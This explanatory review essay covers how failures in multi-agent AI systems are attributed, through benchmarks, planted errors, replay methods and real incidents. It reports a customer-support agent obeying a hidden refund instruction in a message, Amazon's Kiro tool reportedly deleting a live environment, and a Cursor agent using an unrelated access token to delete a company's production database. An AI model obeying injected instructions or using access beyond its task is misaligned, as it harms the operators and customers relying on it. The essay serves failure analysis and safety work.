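| CHIEF, without the correct answer | 69 | 72 | 46 | 29 |
| CHIEF, as run by the ReCast group | – | – | 40 | 24 |
| ReCast | – | – | 45 | 33 |

These rows use different models, and the first uses fewer logs, so small differences mean little. Still, a recent model with a plain prompt finds the step about as well as a three-stage analysis method built on an older model. FAMAS, a method that reruns the failed task many times, has the highest step score on long logs in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 41 percent.

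The latest advances are small in absolute terms. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports an improvement of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best step score on the long logs, which is two logs out of 58. If each expert had labelled all 58 logs and their doubts were spread evenly, each would have been unsure about roughly 9 to 17 labels. The two-log lead could disappear if the experts changed a few labels.

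A ranked list may be more useful than a single answer. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent logs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first only 36 percent of the time, but in the top five 78 percent of the time.

Activations may also contain information that a model's answers leave out. In the *Mechanistic Study*, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, named the right step in 13 percent of short logs when asked to go step by step. A simple classifier trained on its activations found the step in 48 percent. The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled logs and the prompted model did not. The classifier may have picked up patterns in the experts' labelling, such as a tendency to blame certain kinds of step, rather than knowledge the model failed to express.

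### Asking the team who failed

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the outside judge with the team itself. After a failure, each agent reviews its own behaviour and reports anything suspicious about the others. The agents read one another's reports, ask questions and vote in private. The method combines the votes to identify an agent, but not a specific step.

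On 121 of the short Who&When logs, the vote matched the experts' label 57.9 percent of the time when all the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 30.6 percent for a single judge using the same model. With two other models, the gains over a single judge were smaller, from 40.5 to 53.7 percent and from 36.4 to 50.4 percent. Neither the agents nor the judge had the correct answer to the team's question.

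However, the comparison gives POIROT an advantage. The researchers tell it how many culprits there are, so its final stage always names exactly one in these logs. The single judge can name several components or none, and either answer counts as wrong. GPT-4o scored over 50 percent on similar logs when it was told to name exactly one, so part of the gap may come from this difference rather than from consulting the team.

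The self-reviews don't explain the gain on these logs either. DeepSeek agents that voted from the log without reviewing their own behaviour scored about 60 percent. The gain probably comes from combining several votes, so a fairer test would also combine several answers from the single judge.

Discussion could make agents much less accurate. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also planted faults in a team of twelve trading agents whose financial data contained a harmless oddity, company results dated later than the day of the simulated trade. DeepSeek agents found the real culprit about 85 percent of the time when they voted independently, but only 36 percent of the time when they read one another's reports before voting. Most of the reports mentioned the oddity, so many agents added the analyst who handled those data to their list of suspects, and that analyst received as many votes as the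 real culprit. Cross-examination recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Under Bayes' rule, twelve agents who have all read the same rumour don't provide twelve independent pieces of evidence. On the Who&When logs, reading the reports raised the share of unanimous votes with DeepSeek from 27 to 57 percent but didn't significantly change accuracy, so unanimity was a poor sign that the team was right.

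### What outputs alone leave out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not all of the input it received. Suppose the sales team's checker objects to the false figure and the writer publishes it anyway. The outputs are the same whether the writer saw the objection and ignored it or never received it because the software that passes messages between agents had cut it out.

Chen and colleagues analysed the 184 Who&When failures and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the culprit from the outputs in at least 21 percent of them (about 39). The official labels for those failures may be partly guesswork.

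TraceElephant, a dataset published in April 2026, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Two of the systems are CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, whose runs were newly recorded. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software, and the dataset treats its planning and tool-using parts as separate agents. A program between the agents and the language model recorded every request and response, so each step includes the agent's full input as well as its output. The logs also include *metadata*, such as each agent's instructions and the design of the system.

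Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and asked the same judge to try again. The judge was GPT-4o with tools for looking up individual steps, and it had the correct answer to the team's question.

| What the judge could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The judge names the right agent 12 percentage points more often with the full log than with outputs alone, and the right step 13 points more often. The paper's "up to 76%" improvement is the relative gain in step accuracy, from 17 to 30 percent. Even with the full log, the judge missed the step in 70 percent of cases.

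This is good evidence that missing inputs matter, because the failures, the labels and the judge all stayed the same. Removing inputs lowered step accuracy more than removing metadata did. The two losses also overlap, since an agent's input usually repeats some of its instructions. With the inputs already removed, removing the metadata as well lowered accuracy by only two more points.

Some of the loss is specific to the experts' rule, which blames the agent that missed its assigned chance to recover. Without the agents' instructions, a judge may be unable to identify which agent was supposed to catch the error. The instructions might matter less under the rule that blames the agent that made the earliest decisive error.

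The result also limits how well better models can do on Who&When. A stronger judge can make better use of the outputs, but it can't recover an input that nobody recorded. In the cases that Chen and colleagues consider ambiguous, a reasonable judge would split its confidence between two agents, but the score counts only one as correct.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed run may have more than one defensible explanation even when the whole log is available. In one of its examples, one analyst thinks a team should have searched the web first and blames the step where it began writing code. Another thinks it was fine to start with code and blames a later step. They agree about what happened but not about how a competent team would have worked.

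MP-Bench, published in March 2026, was built to measure this kind of disagreement. It contains 289 logs from the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three experts, hired through a freelance platform after technical interviews and trial annotations, each read every log independently and did not have to agree. They marked every step as contributing to the failure or not, with a reason and a description of what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

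All three experts marked only 16 percent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Another 28 percent had marks from two experts, and 56 percent had a mark from just one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer where several were reasonable. They therefore score how well a model ranks the steps. They run each model on a log three times and rank the steps by how often it marks them as at fault. The score, nDCG, ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that all three experts marked come first. A step in first place counts in full, one in second place counts 63 percent as much, and one in third place counts half as much.

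On this measure the models did far better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining one answer from each of three different models raised the scores to up to 0.82 and 0.50. Answers from different models disagreed more than repeated answers from one model, so asking a second model was more likely to turn up something new. The models' explanations scored about 8 out of 10 for agreement with the experts' reasons, though another language model did the scoring.

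These results show that models can identify much of what experts notice. They don't establish that requiring a single answer caused the low scores on Who&When, because most of the models were newer than GPT-4o, each had three attempts, and the ranking measure gives partial credit. A direct test would score the same answers to the same logs with both measures.

Better models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which is only slightly newer than GPT-4o, scored 0.43 on the long logs, almost level with the best model. But a large part of the original failure was due to the model's weakness, since scores on Who&When itself have risen sharply with no change to its labels. GPT-4o's best step score on the short logs was 26 percent, while 2026 models reach about 50 percent with plain prompts.

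TraceElephant's figures for agreement between experts offer another check. Before any discussion, its three annotators had an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. These are values of *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the calculation treats each step as a separate category, a value of 0.64 means that two annotators chose different steps at most 36 percent of the time. That is well below MP-Bench's 60 percent, but 0.64 is corrected for chance and the 60 percent is not, so the two are not on the same scale.

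A rough conversion is possible from the shares of steps that one, two or three experts marked. If $f$ is the fraction of all steps that anybody marked, the shares give

$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.52}{1 - 0.53f}.$$

This is at most 0.48 for any value of $f$. In and colleagues don't report the figure, but it suggests that their experts agreed less than TraceElephant's, even after allowing for chance.

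TraceElephant's annotators looked for one step and shared a rule for choosing it, while MP-Bench had its experts judge every step and deliberately gave them no guidance about what counts as a good strategy. Some of the disagreement in MP-Bench is therefore about standards. A clear rule can reduce the disagreement but not remove all of it, since TraceElephant's annotators still chose different steps in a substantial minority of cases.

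A model as good as one of TraceElephant's annotators should match another annotator's choice of step at least 64 percent of the time. With the full log, GPT-4o matched the final labels only 30 percent of the time. Disagreement between experts therefore makes a perfect score unrealistic, but it doesn't explain a score this low. This argument is weakened by uncertainty about how many logs the agreement figures cover, because Chen and colleagues describe dividing the logs among the annotators in the first round.

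Later work has begun to allow for ambiguity. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in Who&When Pro, a newer collection, have several acceptable answers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) trains its method without labels for individual steps, partly because such labels are expensive and often ambiguous.

### An informed judgement, not a tested cause

An expert who labels an error as decisive is predicting that correcting it would have saved the task. The experts who labelled Who&When did not test their predictions by rerunning the agents with the error corrected. Chen and colleagues note that many of the failures they studied came from flaws in system design, so correcting one step might not have saved the task.

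The automated methods, like the experts, mostly predict whether a repair would have worked. The last stage of the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling* is called "counterfactual verification", but in it a language model judges whether a repair would have worked. The paper describes this as consistent with how the experts produced the labels. When such a method matches a label, the model and the experts have made the same prediction. If both tend to overlook the same kind of cause, such as a badly designed message system, comparing the method's answers with the labels will not reveal the error.

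The share of experts who mark a step is useful for deciding which steps to inspect first, as In and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't give the probability that the step caused the failure. If two of MP-Bench's three experts blame a step, that doesn't make it 67 percent likely that correcting it would have saved the task, because even all three could blame an obvious mistake that made no difference.

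Expert judgement is still better for questions about duty. Correcting either the searcher or the checker would have saved the sales team's report, so running the team again could not show which of them the developer should hold to account. That depends on the job each agent had, which somebody who has read their instructions can judge.

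## Planted errors and re-run logs

Researchers can plant errors or replay runs to test whether changing a step would have changed the outcome, which experts who label logs can only predict.

Researchers can carry out the but-for test, instead of imagining its result, by planting an error or replaying a failed run. To plant an error in the sales team, a researcher takes a run in which the searcher correctly answered 500, changes the answer to 800, and lets the checker and the writer continue. The researcher keeps the altered run only if it fails. To replay the failed run, the researcher restores the team to the moment before the searcher answered, supplies 500, and sees whether the report is correct.

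In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both planted errors and re-runs to label more than 2,000 failures from six agent systems. For each failed run, a language model given the right answer proposes a small correction to each step in order. The agents continue from the corrected step, and the first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error. For each successful run, a model corrupts randomly chosen steps one at a time until the run fails.

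Re-execution removes an ambiguity in the original definition of a decisive error, because the later agents actually respond to the correction. Jin and colleagues also define the error by re-execution in *ReCast*. But the procedure printed in *AgenTracer* tries each correction only once. If the real error is at step 10 and each replay that corrects an earlier step has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by luck, the search would stop early and label the wrong step about 61 percent of the time.

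### Thousands of planted errors

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, 67 times as many as the expert-labelled Who&When. They come from 26 benchmarks and involve text, images and video. To inject a failure, the researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and let the run resume.

Because the original run succeeded, the researchers know where the error entered, but not necessarily who deserves the blame. If they plant a false figure in the searcher's answer, they label the searcher as responsible, even though the checker missed the error without any interference. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker would be responsible because it had the last assigned chance to recover.

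In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 9,533 runs by altering what an agent read or replacing what it produced. They used 14 kinds of error that other researchers had found in natural failures, such as withholding information from another agent or skipping a check. To keep luck from affecting the result, they chose settings that made the agents' outputs as repeatable as possible and started only from runs that succeeded under those settings.

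Some of these runs contain errors in several agents, and the label lists all of them. But a run's failure doesn't show that every planted error contributed to it. If the researchers corrupted both the searcher and an agent that draws charts, the searcher's false figure alone might have ruined the report. They would have to remove each error separately to learn which ones mattered.

Training on planted and replayed errors helps with failures that agents produce on their own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on their labels and tested it on Who&When. When given the correct answers to the tasks, the model identified the labelled agent in 69 percent of the long logs, compared with 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. It identified the labelled step in 21 percent, compared with 17 percent, a difference of only two logs out of 58.

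They also gave the model's diagnoses to agent teams before the teams retried the same tasks, and reported performance gains of 4.8 to 14.2 percent. This is evidence that the diagnoses are useful, but advice can help a team without identifying what caused its last failure.

### How planted errors give themselves away

Planting an error can leave clues to where it is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without using the task or the other steps, and then picks the step with the highest score.

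The classifier found the planted error in all 311 cases from ALFAgent, which plays text games. GPT-4.1 read the whole run in each case and found the error in 59 percent. On 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents, the classifier found 95 percent of the planted errors.

In one of those cases, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book wasn't there. A judge that understands the run could notice the contradiction, but the classifier relied mostly on the wording of the agent's reasoning, including common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Without the reasoning, its accuracy on ALFAgent fell to 21 percent. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the mistakes are unusually plain in the reasoning or whether the reasoning carries traces of the instruction that caused them.

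The ALFAgent logs contain an even simpler clue. The steps resumed after the planted error record no reasoning, so always choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer 99.7 percent of the time.

Xu and Gao trained two small models on the ALFAgent labels, and both scored at least 99.7 percent. Xu and Gao then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, leaving the error unchanged. The smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 percentage points, and the larger one's fell by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 dropped 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 9, though neither had been trained on these labels. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which would not help them on an ordinary log.

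Another dataset, AFTraj, allows a comparison between planted and natural failures. Its test set has 108 planted errors and 55 natural ones.

| Judge | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step word classifier | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The two judges, GPT-4.1 and the classifier, tie only because of the test's mix of natural and planted failures. GPT-4.1 would score higher than the classifier if more of the failures were natural, and lower if more were planted.

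Some of the contrast may come from differences between the tasks, since every coding failure in the test is planted. Xu and Gao therefore examined 468 failures from agentic tasks alone. They compared a word classifier with one that used only features such as a step's position and length. The word classifier was more accurate on planted errors (64 percent against 45) but less accurate on natural ones (58 percent against 63). This is good evidence that planted errors have distinctive wording, even within one type of task.

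### When blaming everybody scores well

The Aegis test uses a score that gives partial credit when a judge names some of the faulty agents. *Precision* is the share of accused agents that are faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty agents that the judge accuses. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Xu and Gao found that accusing every agent in every run scores 49.2 percent on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. This strategy produces many false accusations but misses few culprits, and in the formula the low number of misses makes up for the false accusations. When the judge had to name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent and accusing every agent scored 1.5 percent.

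A small part of the tie comes from names in the labels that differ from those in the logs only in capitalization or spacing. Correcting these names gives GPT-4.1 a 4-point lead on the lenient score, compared with its 19-point lead on exact sets.

Newer models score higher, but the lenient measure can still make their diagnoses look better than they are. *ASCon* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73 percent for naming faulty agents in Aegis, but only 11 percent when it also had to identify each agent's kind of error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have their own collection of planted faults, covering rehabilitation and trading teams, and count a prediction as correct only if it names all the faulty agents and no others.

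### Replaying one decision many times

Replay can start from a failure that nobody planted. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful act is issuing the refund, but the agent decides to do it in an earlier step.

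Shah's method looks for that decision as follows.

1. Record everything the agent had before each step, including its instructions, its tools and the messages so far.
2. Choose a step, keep all the earlier steps as they were, and have the same model make that decision again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end. Repeat this many times and count how often the bad outcome returns.
4. Subtract that share from the observed run's result, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
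5. Do the same for every other step.

*Resampling* means making a decision again from the same information to test whether the agent might ordinarily have chosen differently. The method can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards.

Random continuations make the results easy to misread. Suppose that after reading the message, the agent decides to issue the refund 60 percent of the time, and always carries out its decision.

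| Step resampled | Reruns that still issue the refund | Apparent effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision because every rerun from the look-up includes a new decision. An observer who replayed the run only once from the look-up would have a 40 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and if it did, might wrongly conclude that the look-up was at fault.

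Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. This is the *point of commitment*, the last point where deciding again could still rescue the run. In the example, it is the decision to refund.

In a team, this rule tends to blame later agents. If the checker sometimes catches false figures, resampling its decision will sometimes save the sales report, so the rule won't blame the searcher. If the writer also sometimes notices them, the rule will blame the writer. *AgenTracer* searches from the beginning and would blame the searcher if supplying 500 saved the report. The two methods can blame different agents for the same failure even if every replay is accurate.

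Resampling can also miss an agent that makes the same mistake every time. If the searcher can find only an outdated web page, it will answer 800 in every rerun, and its decision will appear to have no effect. Forcing the answer to 500 would reveal the effect. Correction is therefore better for finding repeatable mistakes, while resampling is better for finding unlucky choices.

### Sharing responsibility between steps

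Sometimes a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this case in a small artificial model where the correct division of responsibility was known. The test used the Shapley value, this time averaging over orders of steps instead of orders of agents:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps, and $v(S)$ is the chance of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent resamples the others.

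Suppose each of the two important steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time when resampled, which is consistent with the total effect in Shah's test. If the agent resamples both steps, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. It rises to 0.30 if one step keeps its recorded mistake, and to 1 if both do. Restoring a step's mistake therefore adds 0.21 to the chance of failure if that step is restored first, and 0.70 if it is restored second. The average is 0.455 for each step.

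Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and approximately zero for an irrelevant third one. Its total was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. Testing one step at a time would count some of the effect twice. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the first has an apparent effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second gives 0.70. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

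The test shows that the calculation works when the model is simple and the answer is known, but not how well the method works on a long conversation. Keeping one recorded action while changing earlier ones can create odd situations, such as a checker approving "800" after the searcher answered 500. The number of combinations also doubles with every extra step, so the program samples orders instead of trying them all.

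### Separating a repair from a second chance

A corrected run may succeed just because the agent got another try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this possibility with a placebo. They restore a simulated office to its exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they repeat the procedure with the agent's original action. If $Y$ is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failure, the score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

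$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t).$$

The researchers tested 13 language models on 62 failed runs, asking each model to propose one replacement action per run. Replaying the original action at a random step succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, so a model could have looked fairly successful without repairing anything.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, proposed replacement actions that led to success in 55.8 percent of continuations. Repeating the original actions at the same steps led to success in about 4.5 percent. The model's score is the difference, 51.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between the 13 models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

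In one run, an agent handled compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email, which succeeded in four or five of the five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models went back nine steps and had the agent read an order, which succeeded three times, compared with none for the placebo. Either change could rescue the run, so a successful repair doesn't show that the repaired step was the only cause or the earliest one.

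Another model changed the amount of a refund just before the email. None of the continuations after this change succeeded, compared with three out of five when the agent repeated its original action. Without the placebo, the change would have scored zero, which would have hidden its harm.

Five continuations are few for judging a single failure. If a correction raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, an evaluator would need about 290 continuations with the change and 290 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Averaging over many failures makes a model's score more reliable, but doesn't make each diagnosis reliable.

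Replay may also add little if a judge doesn't use it well. When Chen and colleagues let their judge replay runs from TraceElephant as well as read the full logs, its step accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 30 percent without replay, a difference of about seven failures out of 220. The test still scored answers against the experts' labels, so a judge that used replay to find a different effective repair would get no credit for it.

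### Failures without a decisive step

Some runs fail because an agent stops too early, so there is no harmful action for a replay to correct. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state, and treated the change as decisive if not.

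Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, had a decisive step by this test. The share was 36 percent for airline tasks and 2 percent for retail tasks. In most of the other failures, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The test checks whether the goal is still reachable. It doesn't re-run the agent, so it can't show how likely the agent was to reach the goal.

When an agent gave up, the researchers labelled the point where it handed the customer to a human or last used a tool, which puts most labels near the end of the run. On three of their five sets of labelled runs, always guessing the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time and beat every method they tested. On the other two, it was right 15 and 41 percent of the time. Among failures with a confirmed decisive step, guessing the last step did little better than chance.

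A high accuracy score can therefore come from knowing where researchers usually put the label. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best simple rule, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. Such rules score at most 12 and 16 percent on the two parts of Zhang and colleagues' Who&When, so position is a much weaker clue in those team logs.

Choosing the last step is also a poor way to repair a run. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change only the final action, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

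### From a step to an agent

The experiments by Shah, Canale and Soulis, and Naagarajan and Streif mostly involve a single agent, which leaves no doubt about who acted. Researchers can use the same controls with teams of agents. They can compare a corrected action with a placebo at the same step, repeat both several times, and check whether the attribution method beats a simple rule such as always blaming the web-browsing agent.

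Testing a whole agent may be more useful than testing its steps. A developer could resample all of the searcher's decisions while the checker and writer respond as usual, then do the same for the other two. The Shapley calculation needs eight combinations for three agents but about a billion for 30 separate steps. Replacing one agent's model with a better one would show whether improving that agent helps, even if it makes the same mistakes on every run.

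Failures to act remain hard to attribute. If the sales report is ready but nobody sends it to the customer, adding a "send" action to any of the three agents' turns would make the task succeed, and only their instructions can show whose job it was to send it.

Teams are also harder to restore, because the developer has to recover each agent's memory and messages as well as the files and databases they share before a replay. Real refunds and emails can't be undone before each attempt. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and Canale and Soulis check that their simulated office reproduces every recorded observation exactly before they change anything. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Replaying a 30-step run 20 times from each step to the end takes 9,300 steps, as many as 310 complete runs.

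Planted errors are easier to produce in large numbers and have a known origin, which makes them useful for training. But they are a poor final test if a judge can tell that they were planted, so the test should include natural failures too. Replay is more practical for a small number of failures important enough to justify the work. Canale and Soulis limited their test to failures that recur. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and its original action had to lead to success in no more than 20 percent of replays from an early step. Their results are therefore more useful for repairing an agent's persistent mistakes than for explaining a single unlucky run.

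## Deployed systems where the responsible agent was disputed or unknown

Researchers can restore a simulated office and run it again, but investigators of a real accident usually have only the records that happened to exist and statements from people who may have to pay for the damage. Sometimes the records don't show who acted, and sometimes people disagree about the cause even though the records show exactly who acted.

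### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss in about 15 minutes. Much of the selling took place in the *E-mini*, a futures contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large US companies. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) had transaction records for each account and sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six types, including small traders and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly.

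The public knew less about who had traded. In their report, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described the largest seller only as a "large fundamental investor". According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day.

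WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the regulators concluded this investor triggered the crash by selling 75,000 contracts through an automated program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

This rule tied the seller's pace to the market's trading volume. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if the market traded 60,000, the program would aim to sell 5,400. High-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth could speed up the sale without adding any lasting demand. An analyst who asked what would have happened if those traders had traded less, but kept the program's sales fixed, would miss this effect.

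Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, did not single out the seller, concluding in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Economic news from Europe had made the market nervous all day, and sellers were struggling to find buyers even before the program started selling contracts worth over $4 billion. The sale could still have been the trigger, since a nervous market can crash after a sale that a calm one would absorb.

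In 2015, US prosecutors charged another suspect, a London trader named Navinder Sarao, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. His plea is good evidence that he spoofed, but not that prices would have held up if he hadn't. Researchers who later examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, though they warned that any claim about its cause needs serious qualification. Transaction records alone could not have settled the question, because they don't include cancelled orders.

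High-frequency traders were also suspected. In a later version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is evidence that they didn't start the crash by suddenly behaving differently. They could still have made it worse, because a trading rule that is harmless on an ordinary day may deepen a fall when buyers are scarce.

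Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in the links between markets. Traders normally buy wherever a price is low and sell wherever it is high, which keeps prices in line and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. A large seller then had to rely on buyers in its own market, which could be extremely expensive. They call their evidence suggestive. A general scare could also explain the timing, if it drove away the traders who link the markets and pushed down prices at the same time.

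Suppose the market would have survived if either the large sale had not happened or the links between markets had held. Then the sale and the broken links are both but-for causes, and a more detailed list of who traded with whom would not show which deserves more blame.

### Amazon's coding tool and the December outage

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The sources put the interruption at 13 hours.

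Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as brief and limited to one service in one region, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The company also told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

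The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. Their accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon accepted that AI tools played some part, but called their involvement a coincidence. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

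If the newspaper's account of the deletion is right, both explanations pass the but-for test. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, and the broad permissions would have caused no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair.

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage doesn't settle how much Kiro contributed, because it doesn't address how likely each tool was to cause it. Suppose Kiro would delete the environment in one of every 100 such tasks, and an engineer with the same permissions in one of every 10,000. Either could cause the outage, but giving the task to Kiro would make it 100 times as likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement included no error rates. A fair test would give Kiro and engineers the same task many times in a copy of the system.

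After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this "sits uneasily" with blaming a user. The new requirement does suggest that the problem went beyond one engineer's mistake to a gap in the company's own rules. But it is poor evidence about Kiro's role, since a reviewer could stop a bad decision by either a person or a program.

Some of this uncertainty disappears when incidents enter a database. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes at least two outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. It mentions Amazon's explanation but treats the tool's actions as central. Yet in both published accounts, Kiro had the permissions it used. A researcher who counted such entries would record the cause as settled when it is still disputed.

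### Bad advice from an old wiki

Another dispute at Amazon, in March 2026, was over failures of its shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code.

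According to Amazon, an AI tool in that incident drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to spread further than it should have. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

This resembles the sales team's false figure, with the wiki as the source of the error and the engineer as the checker who missed it. Under the rule of the earliest decisive error, the tool is the first agent to blame, since a wiki doesn't act. Whoever should have updated the page could also be blamed. Under the rule of the last assigned chance to recover, the engineer is responsible if checking the advice was part of the job. Amazon mainly blames the systems that failed to contain the mistake. All three accounts can be right about the events, but "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend if the engineer would not have made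 the mistake without the tool's advice.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of failures going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing, and knowing who made it would not show which version was right.

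### A deleted database and a confession

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Nobody disputes that the agent sent the command. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post Abdelwahab wrote for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, reproduces the command.

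The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold live data. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token gave access to everything in the account and that Railway's system for choosing tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

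Several changes would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks for help | no deletion command |
| The token works only in the test environment | Railway refuses the command |
| Railway applies the 48-hour delay to programs too | the customer can undo the deletion |

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the agent, Railway, and the wider industry, which he said was connecting agents to live systems without adequate safeguards. Railway changed its software to apply the delay to every deletion. That was a sensible fix whoever was most at fault, because it also protects customers from their own mistakes.

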